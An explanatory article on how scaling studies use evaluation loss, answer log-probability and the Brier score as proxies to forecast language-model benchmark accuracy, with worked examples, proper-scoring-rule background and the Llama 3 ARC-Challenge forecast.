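# Evaluation loss, log-probability and Brier score as proxies for benchmark accuracy in scaling studies

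## Why do scaling studies use a stand-in for benchmark accuracy?

A scaling study trains a series of small language models, measures how performance changes as the models grow, and extends the trend to a model that nobody has trained yet. Most readers of these forecasts care about benchmark accuracy, the share of questions in a fixed test that a model answers correctly. Accuracy gives a poor trend when the models are small, so many studies first predict a smoother quantity, called a proxy, and then convert it into accuracy. Three common proxies are evaluation loss, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text that it did not see in training; the log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer; and the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities for the listed answers are from the truth.

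Developers can rarely afford to repeat a large training run, so they test data and designs on small models first. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of its released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work.

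### Next-token probabilities and training compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one. After "The dog needs a", a model might give 0.08 to "bath", 0.05 to "walk" and almost nothing to "of". The probability of a longer continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given all the earlier tokens. If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.2 and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the answer has probability 0.1.

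Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in the training text. Researchers then test the model on held-out text, which they kept out of training. Evaluation loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in the held-out text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

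Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). A good estimate for ordinary language models is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research institute that tracks AI models, attributes the six to about two operations per parameter to run each token through the network, plus about four more to work backwards through it and calculate how to adjust the parameters.

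Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used sixteen small models to predict the performance of two much larger ones. Their smallest run had 190 million parameters and 3.8 billion tokens, which works out to about 4×10^18 FLOPs. The larger target had 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens, or 3.9×10^23 FLOPs, about 90,000 times as much. The method is attractive because all the small models together used less than 1% of the compute of the two targets. Even those targets are modest by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOPs.

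### The basic scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to models that researchers have trained, that relates performance to scale. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularised the most common form after training more than 400 models:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite model, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on finite data. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. The constants E, A, B, α and β come from the fit to the small models.

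*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the constants in the 2022 paper fitted its own data badly, and re-estimated them from points recovered from one of its charts: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens should reach a loss of about 2.53. Making both the model and the data ten times larger, which takes a hundred times the compute, should lower the loss to about 2.13. The combined penalty for limited model size and limited data falls from 0.71 to 0.31, while the floor, E, does not change.

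Researchers have found that loss follows curves like this over many orders of magnitude of scale, which is why they trust forecasts from small models. The forecasts also depend on how thoroughly researchers tune those models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings, such as learning rate, they tried at each scale. With 4 combinations, no law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated weakly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

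### Scoring a multiple-choice question

Most of the benchmarks in this literature are multiple-choice tests, and researchers usually score them from the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, without having it write anything. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a common standard for such tests, describes two formats. One of its examples, a grade-school science question, asks what Earth's core mostly consists of and offers basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the four options as A to D, and the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability. In the other format, the prompt contains only the question. The scorer places each answer text after it in turn, and the model's answer is the text it gives the highest probability.

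Small models are bad at answering multiple-choice questions by letter. Bhagia and colleagues note that this ability does not emerge until a model has several billion parameters, so studies built on small models mostly score the text of each answer instead. A long answer tends to get a lower probability than a short one, whether or not it is correct, because more probabilities are multiplied together. Studies usually correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the answer's length in tokens or characters, or by comparing it with the probability of the same answer without the question.

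In either format, each question is scored 1 or 0, and accuracy is the average of these scores. A model that picked at random among four options would score 25% in the long run, which is called the chance level.

### Why accuracy is awkward to extrapolate

Suppose a small model gives the correct answer, "iron", a probability of 1% and "magma" 3%. A larger model gives iron 2.5% and magma still 3%. Both models get the question wrong and score 0, although the larger one has closed most of the gap. A third model gives iron 3.5%, with magma unchanged, and scores 1. Most of the improvement has no effect on the score, which then changes all at once. Averaging over many questions partly smooths this out, since different questions flip at different scales, but if a benchmark is hard for every small model in the series, their scores will still be flat. Researchers dispute whether the sudden rises that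 follow such flat stretches reflect a real change in the models or only the all-or-nothing scoring.

Benchmark accuracy is hard to forecast when the smaller models' scores are flat. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example using GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The model has to write out its answer, so chance level is close to zero. In the model series studied, scores stay at the noise floor until about 10^22 FLOPs. A standard curve fitted to the accuracies of models of up to 10^20 FLOPs predicted a score 13 percentage points too low for a model of 10^23 FLOPs, which scored 25.9%. Adding models of up to 10^22 FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points.

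Accuracy also has an upper limit of 100%, and it may level off below that because some popular benchmarks contain ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys. Plotted against scale, accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve that is flat near chance, steep in the middle, and flat again near the ceiling. Small models often fall on the lower flat part, where their accuracy gives very little information about where the rise will begin or how steep it will be.

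Noise makes accuracy at the low end even harder to read. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, so the measured accuracy p has a standard error, which is √(p(1−p)/n) for n independent questions. OpenBookQA, a science benchmark, has 500 test questions, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. At the same score, the standard error is about 0.4 points for MMLU, a broad knowledge test with 14,042 questions. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, warns that a two-point gap between two models is often within the noise on a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

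Scores also fluctuate during training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge, another science test, ranged over 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 saved versions of 1-billion-parameter models. Across 30 benchmarks, they also found that the noisier ones tended to have larger forecast errors, though the relation was loose (a correlation of 0.65).

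### Two-stage and direct prediction

Researchers can forecast accuracy from small models in two ways. In direct prediction, they fit a curve from training compute to accuracy. In two-stage prediction, they fit one curve from scale to a proxy and another from the proxy to accuracy, then chain them. Scale here can be training compute or, as in Bhagia and colleagues' work, model size and data size separately.

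Suppose a developer has trained three models and wants to know how a fourth, trained with a hundred times the compute of the largest, will do on a four-option multiple-choice benchmark.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Evaluation loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 3.05 | 25% |
| 10^20 | 2.80 | 27% |
| 10^21 | 2.60 | 33% |
| 10^23 (not yet trained) | ? | ? |

If the loss floor is 1.80, the gap above it shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute (1.25, 1.00, 0.80), and two more tenfold increases put the new model's loss at about 2.31. The developer then draws an S-shaped curve of accuracy against loss, running from 25% to 100% and passing through the three observed points. At a loss of 2.31, this curve gives a two-stage forecast of about 63%. For the direct forecast, the developer draws the same kind of curve for accuracy against the logarithm of compute. It also passes through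 all three points, to the nearest percentage point, but gives a forecast of 77%.

So the two curves agree on the models the developer has already trained but differ by 14 points on the model being forecast. The proxy also doesn't remove noise in the accuracies, because the curve from loss to accuracy still has to be fitted to them. If the third model had scored 32% instead of 33%, the two-stage forecast would fall to about 56% and the direct one to about 69%. The proxy provides a well-behaved first step and a different assumption about the shape of the second. Some researchers leave out accuracies that are too close to chance. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), which favours direct prediction, fits its main curve only to runs at least five points above chance. Under that rule, only one row of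 the table would remain, and the developer would need to train more models.

### What a proxy has to do

Two-stage prediction works only if the proxy is predictable from scale and determines accuracy. It is easy to find a quantity that meets just one of these conditions. Training compute is itself a measure of scale, so it meets the first, but models with equal compute can score very differently if their training data differs. Accuracy trivially meets the second, but a proxy is needed because accuracy does not extrapolate from scale.

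Evaluation loss on general text is easy to predict from scale because the basic scaling law describes it directly, but it may not track accuracy on a particular benchmark. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the usual method assumes that average loss alone is enough to predict performance on every task, and that an S-shaped (logistic) curve describes the relation. Yet a model could lower its average loss by getting better at predicting recipes and sports reports, and know no more about Earth's core than before. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) notes that generic loss is smooth but doesn't reflect the specific task, whereas direct evaluation does but is often uninformative early in training. The log-probability of the correct answer and the Brier score both use the benchmark's own questions, so they should track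 accuracy more closely. Whether they are as easy to predict from scale as loss is has to be tested.

Developers use small models to choose between data sets, architectures and training recipes. In the simplest version, which Heineman and colleagues study, a developer trains one small model on each of two data sets and uses the data set that gave the better result for the large run. Only the order of the two results matters here, so a proxy that made every forecast ten points too low would still lead the developer to the right data.

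People who want to predict what the next model can do have little room for error. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention safety teams that try to anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities. If these teams forecast accuracy ten points too low, they could prepare too late.

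## What do evaluation loss, log-probability and Brier score measure?

Researchers calculate all three proxies from the probabilities a model gives to text, but they use different text for each. They use general text for evaluation loss, only the correct answer to each benchmark question for the answer log-probability, and all the listed answers for the Brier score.

### Evaluation loss

In symbols, for a held-out text of T tokens:

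evaluation loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

The sum runs over the T tokens, and ln is the natural logarithm. Papers also call this quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.53, the scaling law's figure for a model with 1 billion parameters, corresponds to a perplexity of about 12.6. On average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 12 or 13 equally likely candidates. Because loss and perplexity can be calculated from each other, Pachocki (2026) treats them as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposes that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models.

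The loss depends on the held-out text, and researchers choose very different ones. OpenAI uses a fixed set from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, code and Wikipedia articles. Patel and colleagues used 10 million tokens of random web documents, and Krajewski and colleagues measured the loss separately on several web collections. If a developer adds more code to the training data, the new model may look much better on OpenAI's set but no better on Krajewski and colleagues' web collections.

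Even within one text, common strings affect the average loss more than rare ones. According to *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for measuring how well models fit different kinds of text, frequent strings can dominate the average and hide subtler differences on other strings. Suppose one token in a thousand is a scientific term that matters for a science test. If a model's loss on those tokens falls by 2, a huge improvement, this lowers its average loss by only 0.002.

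The choice of text doesn't always matter. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how fast downloadable models gain capability at a constant perplexity, and got similar results from code, web text and miscellaneous training data.

### Loss per token and loss per byte

Two models with different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, are hard to compare on loss per token. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens leaves fewer of them to predict, but each one is harder. The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead. A byte is a unit of computer storage, and an English letter takes up one. *Byte Language Models* gives the conversion, where B is the number of bytes:

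bits per byte = (T/B) × evaluation loss / ln 2

For a model with four bytes per token, a loss of 2.53 per token is 0.91 bits per byte. A model with five bytes per token and the same 0.91 bits per byte would have a loss of 3.16 per token, although both models predict the text equally well.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers call it tokenizer-independent. The paper considers untrained models, which give every token in the vocabulary about the same probability. A larger vocabulary raises the number of bits per token and lowers the number of tokens per byte, but these two effects don't cancel out. On English web text, the untrained model with the best bits per byte has a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Even without training, these models benefit from patterns in text, because the tokenizer's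 designers built it from data and made common strings into single tokens.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also found a similar problem in trained models. They used 85 versions of one network, which other researchers had trained on the same documents with a different tokenizer each time. They compared each version's bits per byte on a benchmark's text with its benchmark score. The strongest of four correlations was −0.30, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. A scaling study can avoid this problem by using the same tokenizer for every model in the series, but this usually isn't possible when comparing model families.

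The choice of unit also complicates comparisons across languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes that a character in a script such as Khmer typically takes three bytes. Dividing by bytes therefore gives Khmer text a number about a third as large as dividing by characters does, whereas in English the two are nearly the same.

### From the answer's log-probability to the Brier score

The answer log-probability uses the same kind of sum as evaluation loss, but only over the tokens of the correct answer:

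answer log-probability = Σ ln p(answer token | question and earlier answer tokens)

Answer log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the correct answer's tokens, given the question in the prompt. It leaves out the tokens of the question and of the wrong answers, so it can rise even when the probability of a wrong answer rises faster.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, set out the steps that lead from this number to accuracy. For one question:

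1. Raise e to the power of the answer log-probability. This gives the raw probability of the correct answer, out of everything the model could write.
2. Do the same for each wrong answer, then divide each raw probability by the total for all the listed answers. This gives the option probabilities, which sum to one.
3. For the Brier score, take the gap between each option probability and the truth, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Square the gaps and add them up.
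4. For accuracy, score 1 if the correct answer has the highest option probability and 0 otherwise.

The first step loses no information, because taking the logarithm reverses it. The second brings in the probabilities of the wrong answers, and the fourth keeps only which answer ranked highest. Schaeffer and colleagues found in their experiments that bringing in the wrong answers and reducing the result to right or wrong each weakened the relation between a question's score and training compute.

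### One question, three models

Take the question about Earth's core again, with iron as the correct answer. Three models give the four answers these probabilities, in the order iron, magma, basalt, quartz:

| Model | Raw probabilities | Answer log-probability | Option probabilities | Brier score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04, 0.05, 0.005, 0.005 | −3.22 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.615 | wrong |
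| B | 0.04, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | −3.22 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.480 | right |
| C | 0.06, 0.08, 0.03, 0.03 | −2.81 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.695 | wrong |

Model A's Brier score is 0.60² + 0.50² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.615. A model that gave all four answers the same probability would score 0.75.

Models A and B have the same answer log-probability and the same option probability for iron. A is wrong because it puts most of the remaining probability on magma, while B is right because it spreads the remainder evenly over the other options. The Brier score reflects this difference. With four options, an option probability above 0.5 for the correct answer guarantees that the model is right, and one below 0.25 guarantees that it is wrong. Between those values, the result depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other options.

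Model C has the best answer log-probability of the three and the worst Brier score. Schaeffer and Koyejo explain cases like this by splitting the negative log-probability of the correct answer into parts. One part, the format term, measures how much probability the model gives to the listed answers as a group. Another, the decision term, measures how much of that probability goes to the correct one:

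−ln p(correct answer) = −ln(total for the listed answers) − ln(option probability of the correct answer)

For models A and B, this is 3.22 = 2.30 + 0.92. For model C, it is 2.81 = 1.61 + 1.20. Model C is better at producing one of the four listed answers at all, and worse at choosing between them. Accuracy depends only on the choice. (A third part, the rendering term, matters when many different texts express the same answer, as happens when models write out their solutions.)

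The format term can be large. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured both terms on four benchmarks for 49 released models with different tokenizers. In all sixteen comparisons, the format term accounted for more of the difference in bits per byte than the decision term did. On MMLU questions scored by letter, the decision term made up at least three quarters of the total but hardly varied between tokenizers, because every model scored at chance level.

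### Correcting for the length of an answer

The example above uses raw probabilities, but most studies adjust for length first, which can change every number calculated from them. Suppose the tokenizer splits "iron" into two tokens, while each of the other three answers is one token. Dividing iron's log-probability by two is the same as replacing 0.04 with its square root, 0.2. Model A's option probabilities become 0.77, 0.19, 0.02 and 0.02. Although the model is unchanged, its Brier score drops from 0.615 to 0.09 and it now gets the question right.

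Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of characters can favor the answer just because it is longer. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.15 and "yes" 0.10, each as a single token. Per token, "no" scores higher. Per character, "no" gets −1.90/2 = −0.95 and "yes" gets −2.30/3 = −0.77, so "yes" scores higher. Gu and colleagues object to this. The usual argument for characters is that they don't depend on the tokenizer, but a scorer only has to rank one model's answers to one question, and those all use the same tokenizer.

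Researchers sometimes correct for answer length in different ways within one study. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) divides by bytes to calculate the loss on the correct answer, but by characters to calculate the answer's probability and the accuracy. This makes little difference in English. But if a study corrects only the proxy or only the accuracy for length, a different answer may score highest under each.

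Answer letters need no correction, since each is a single short label. But scores depend heavily on whether the options are letters or texts. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested several models both ways on ARC-Challenge. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with answer texts and 72.4% with letters, while GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, close to chance. A proxy calculated from answer texts may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on the lettered version of the same benchmark. Biderman and colleagues also note that many companies offer access to their models without revealing log-probabilities. Outsiders can't calculate any of the three proxies for those models in the usual way.

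### Averaging over questions

Researchers can average either the log-probabilities or the probabilities of the correct answers across a benchmark's questions, and the two averages can rank models differently. Suppose one model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001 to the correct answers to two questions, and another assigns 0.1 to both. The first model has the higher average probability (0.25 against 0.10), but the second has the higher average log-probability (−2.30 against −3.80).

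Average log-probability depends most on the questions where the model does worst, while average probability depends most on those where it does best. If a small model gives nearly every correct answer a tiny probability, raising those probabilities from 0.0001 to 0.001 hardly changes the average probability but increases the average log-probability by about 2.3. Average log-probability is therefore more informative for small models on hard questions, but a few questions with extremely low probabilities can dominate it.

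### Why forecasters use proper scoring rules

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters would play the scoring system and state something other than what they believed. The paper's remedy was to ask for probabilities and to score n forecasts over r possible outcomes with

P = (1/n) × Σ Σ (f − E)²

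where f is the probability that the forecaster gave to an outcome, and E is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The score runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for complete certainty about the wrong outcome every time.

Brier gives an example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would score 0.42, and one who was always certain it would stay dry would score 0.60. These last two forecasters have the same accuracy, 70%, if we count only the outcome each thought more likely. Their Brier scores differ because the first forecaster's probabilities reflected the uncertainty.

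A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it as a rule under which forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true probabilities, and only by doing so. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Suppose that the true chance of rain is 60%. The table shows what a forecaster can expect from saying so, and from claiming to be certain of rain:

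| Stated chance of rain | Brier score (lower is better) | Negative log score (lower is better) | Probability given to the outcome (higher is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 60% |
| 100% | 0.80 | infinite | 0.60 | 60% |

A forecaster gets the best expected Brier and log scores by reporting the probability they believe. If they think rain is more likely than not, exaggerating doesn't change their accuracy, since any forecast above 50% counts as predicting rain. Gneiting and Raftery classify accuracy as proper but not strictly proper. The average probability given to the outcome is a worse measure because it rewards false certainty, which is one reason to be careful about using the average probability of the correct answer as a proxy for benchmark accuracy. Similarly, a model whose preferred option is correct on 60% of a set of two-option questions gets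 its best Brier and log scores by giving that option a probability of 0.6.

### Why studies apply the log score to text and the Brier score to options

Evaluation loss and the negative log-probability of the answer are both log scores with the sign reversed. The log score suits text because it requires only the probability of the text that occurred. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) cites a proof that, with more than two possible outcomes, the log score is essentially the only proper scoring rule with this property. The Brier score requires a probability for every alternative. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible texts of ten tokens, which is too many to sum the squared errors over. A multiple-choice question has only about four alternatives, so the Brier score is practical to compute.

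There are ways around this. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, trained translation and summarisation models by applying the Brier score to one token at a time, so that the alternatives are the tokens in the vocabulary. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) estimates a Brier score for short runs of text from pairs of samples from the model, a method that works even for models that don't provide probabilities. In scaling studies, though, "Brier score" usually means the score computed over a list of answer options.

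### How the scores treat confident errors

Suppose a model gives the correct answer an option probability of 0.01 and one wrong answer 0.97. Its negative log score over the options is 4.6 and its Brier score is 1.92. If the correct answer's probability falls to 0.0001 and the wrong answer's rises to 0.9997, the negative log score doubles to 9.2, while the Brier score rises only to 2.00, its maximum.

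*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) argues that the log score makes sense for people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. Shao and colleagues note that critics see the log score's lack of a limit as a weakness. This could matter on a benchmark with errors in its answer key. If the key marks a wrong answer as correct and a model gives that answer a probability of one in a billion, that question alone adds 0.021 to the average negative log score of a 1,000-question test, but at most 0.002 to the average Brier score.

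The two rules also disagree about milder errors. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8, and two forecasters say 0.9 and 0.7. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.34 because they are equally far from the truth. But the forecaster who said 0.7 has the better expected negative log score, 0.53 against 0.54 (lower is better). *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that the log score favors the lower of two equally distant forecasts whenever the event is more likely than not. Du (2020) makes the broader point in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that strictly proper rules can rank forecasters differently unless one of them is perfect. Small language models are far from perfect, so the choice of rule can change which one scores better.

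Gneiting and Raftery describe a result that helps relate these scores to accuracy, at least for questions with two options. If people act on a forecast only when the probability exceeds some threshold, and different people have different thresholds, a proper score amounts to a weighted total of the losses from their bad decisions. The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight. The log score weights a threshold q by 1/(q(1−q)), which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01. Accuracy depends only on the threshold of 0.5, so changes in probability near 0 or 1 never affect it, but they have much more influence on the log score than on the Brier score. This is a reason to expect the Brier score to follow accuracy more closely, although it doesn't show which score is easier to predict from scale.

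### Why neither score determines accuracy

On a four-option question, a right answer can have a Brier score from 0 to 0.75, and a wrong one a score from 0.5 to 2. These ranges overlap, so a wrong answer can have a better score than a right one. Suppose a fourth model gives iron an option probability of 0.28 and the other three answers 0.24 each. It gets the question right with a Brier score of 0.69, while model A gets it wrong with a better score of 0.615. The log of the option probability for iron is also better for model A, at −0.92 compared with −1.27 for the fourth model.

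Averages over a whole benchmark can be related to accuracy more predictably. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a simpler Brier score, the squared gap between a model's confidence in its chosen answer and 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. If the average and spread of that confidence stay the same among right answers and among wrong answers, the average score is a linear function of accuracy. For example, a model that is always 80% confident when right and 60% confident when wrong would score 0.36 − 0.32 × accuracy, which is 0.20 at an accuracy of 50% and 0.12 at 75%. But a larger model that is also more confident than a smaller one will fall on a different line.

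## How is a proxy turned into a predicted accuracy, and how is the fit judged?

The second stage of a two-stage prediction converts the large model's expected proxy value into an accuracy. This proxy value usually lies beyond those of all the small models, so the predicted accuracy depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

### The logistic curve

The most common choice is a logistic curve, also called a sigmoid. Krajewski and colleagues use the simplest version to compare proxies:

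accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−a × proxy + b))

This curve is S-shaped, approaching 0% accuracy at one end and 100% at the other, and it crosses 50% where the proxy equals b/a. The parameter a sets the steepness. Around the crossing point, accuracy changes by a/4 per unit of the proxy. The value of a is positive for the answer log-probability and negative for evaluation loss and the Brier score, where lower is better. Changing b slides the curve sideways.

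Zero is the wrong lower limit for a multiple-choice test. A curve that approaches zero can fit the flat stretch near chance level only by being shallow, so it rises too slowly later. The three models in the earlier example of two-stage prediction had losses of 3.05, 2.80 and 2.60 and accuracies of 25%, 27% and 33%. The best two-parameter curve with a floor of zero gives 24%, 29% and 32%, which looks like a good fit. But at the large model's expected loss of 2.31, it predicts only 38%, whereas the curve with a floor of 25% predicted 63%.

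The four-parameter version adds a floor and a ceiling. For a proxy such as loss, it is

accuracy = floor + (ceiling − floor)/(1 + e^(k × (loss − L₀)))

Here L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between floor and ceiling, and k sets the steepness. Bhagia and colleagues fitted this curve, written slightly differently, to eight benchmarks, using the negative log-probability of the correct answer in bits per byte as the loss. The table shows five of the results. The last column gives the change in accuracy for a 0.01 change in loss at the steepest point of the curve.

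| Benchmark | Chance level | Fitted floor | Fitted ceiling | L₀ | Change per 0.01 of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 26% | 100% | 0.62 | 0.9 points |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 26% | 99% | 0.77 | 2.3 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 22% | 100% | 0.71 | 1.2 points |
| PIQA | 50% | 54% | 100% | 0.96 | 0.6 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 14% | 100% | 1.13 | 0.5 points |

Where the curve that maps loss to accuracy is steep, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted accuracy. On HellaSwag, if the loss forecast is off by 0.02, the accuracy forecast can be off by almost five percentage points.

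The fitted floors don't always match the chance level. The floor for CommonsenseQA is six points below chance, probably because few of the models used in the fit were weak enough to show where the curve flattens. Small models don't show the ceiling either, so Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial data point with a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%.

In the three-model example, the floor matters much more than the ceiling. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 90% only moves the forecast from 63% to 61%. Lowering the floor from 25% to 24% moves it to 57%, although the curve still matches all three accuracies to the nearest percentage point. It therefore helps to measure the floor separately. For their direct predictions, Krajewski and colleagues estimated each multiple-choice benchmark's chance level by averaging the scores of ten tiny models. They then rescaled accuracy so that this level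 became zero:

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − chance level)/(1 − chance level)

With a chance level of 25%, a score of 33% becomes about 11%.

Some data don't follow a logistic curve. When Bhagia and colleagues switched to questions with lettered answer options, accuracy stayed at chance early in training, jumped, and then grew slowly. The jump came at a different point for each of the two large models, and no logistic curve fitted both. Even where the shape is right, the fit can be sensitive to the starting values and settings of the fitting program, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* notes.

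### Straight lines and exponential curves

The simplest alternative is a straight line, accuracy = a + b × loss, which fits the S-shaped curve well in the middle and badly at the ends. A line tangent to the ARC-Challenge curve at its midpoint reaches 100% at a loss of 0.37, where the curve is at 91%. Krajewski and colleagues tried both the line and a four-parameter logistic in two-stage predictions. Averaged over their benchmarks, the logistic fitted more closely, with a typical error of 1.7 points against 2.3 for the line, but it was no better at predicting the accuracy of larger models.

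Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, proposed an exponential curve from evaluation loss to the error rate, which is one minus accuracy:

error = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)

A very weak model has an error rate of about ε. As the loss falls, the error drops below ε at an accelerating rate, which γ controls. In terms of perplexity, the same curve is ε − k × perplexity^(−γ). Gadre and colleagues give a simple case that produces this form, in which a model must output a five-token answer exactly and gives each correct token a probability of 1/perplexity. Its accuracy is then perplexity^(−5), which is 3% at a perplexity of 2 and 13% at 1.5.

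In terms of accuracy, this curve has a floor but no ceiling, and closely resembles the lower part of a logistic curve. It suits models still well below the midpoint. The table shows all four shapes fitted to the three-model example. The curves with a floor pass exactly through the second and third models, and the other two are least-squares fits.

| Curve | Floor | Ceiling | Typical miss on the three models | Forecast at a loss of 2.31 |
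|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | none | none | 1.1 points | 37% |
| Two-parameter logistic | 0% | 100% | 1.1 points | 38% |
| Four-parameter logistic | 25% | 100% | 0.2 points | 63% |
| Exponential | 25% | none | 0.2 points | 85% |

The last two curves fit equally well, but their forecasts differ by 22 points. We would need to test a model from higher up the curve to tell which is right.

Gadre and colleagues had the same problem with real models. They measured loss on C4, a collection of web text, and averaged the error rate over 17 tasks. They fitted the exponential curve to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and forecast the average error of a model with 6.9 billion. The forecast was off by 0.05% of the true value for models trained on one data set, and by 0.14% and 2.94% for two others. When they left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the forecast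 that had been off by 0.05% was off by 10.64%.

Their forecasts for single tasks were much worse than their forecast for the 17-task average. On HellaSwag, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82% of its true value, depending on the training data. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel in an average, so an accurate 17-task forecast is weak evidence that the forecast for any one benchmark is accurate.

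Researchers have since tried more flexible mappings. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicts accuracy from losses on many different texts instead of one average loss. It reports low errors on 14 benchmarks, but an accurate fit needed more than 200 validation sets. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fixed curve with a neural network and reports an average error of 1.99% over 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves. The network also receives the model's earlier accuracies and its losses on individual tokens, so this extra information may contribute as much to the lower error as the flexible shape does.

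### The Llama 3 forecast

Meta used a two-stage prediction in 2024 to forecast how its largest Llama 3 model would score on ARC-Challenge. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. The developers trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs. At each compute budget, they estimated which model size gave the lowest loss.
2. For these best models, they calculated the negative log-likelihood of the correct ARC-Challenge answers, normalised for length, and fitted a straight line relating it to training compute on a logarithmic scale.
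3. They fitted a sigmoid from this negative log-likelihood to accuracy. Here they added the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small models.
4. They extended the line to the planned model's 3.8×10^25 FLOPs and converted the result into an accuracy with the sigmoid.

The planned model, with 405 billion parameters, used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small ones. According to Meta's paper, the forecast only slightly underestimated the model's final score. This is impressive for such a large extrapolation, but it is one forecast on one benchmark.

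The Llama 2 models were important because they provided data for the upper part of the curve. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried a similar two-stage forecast on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K without any stronger models to help fit the sigmoid. The small models all scored near zero, so the fitted curve stayed near zero too, and the forecast for the largest model was off by 16 to 24 points.

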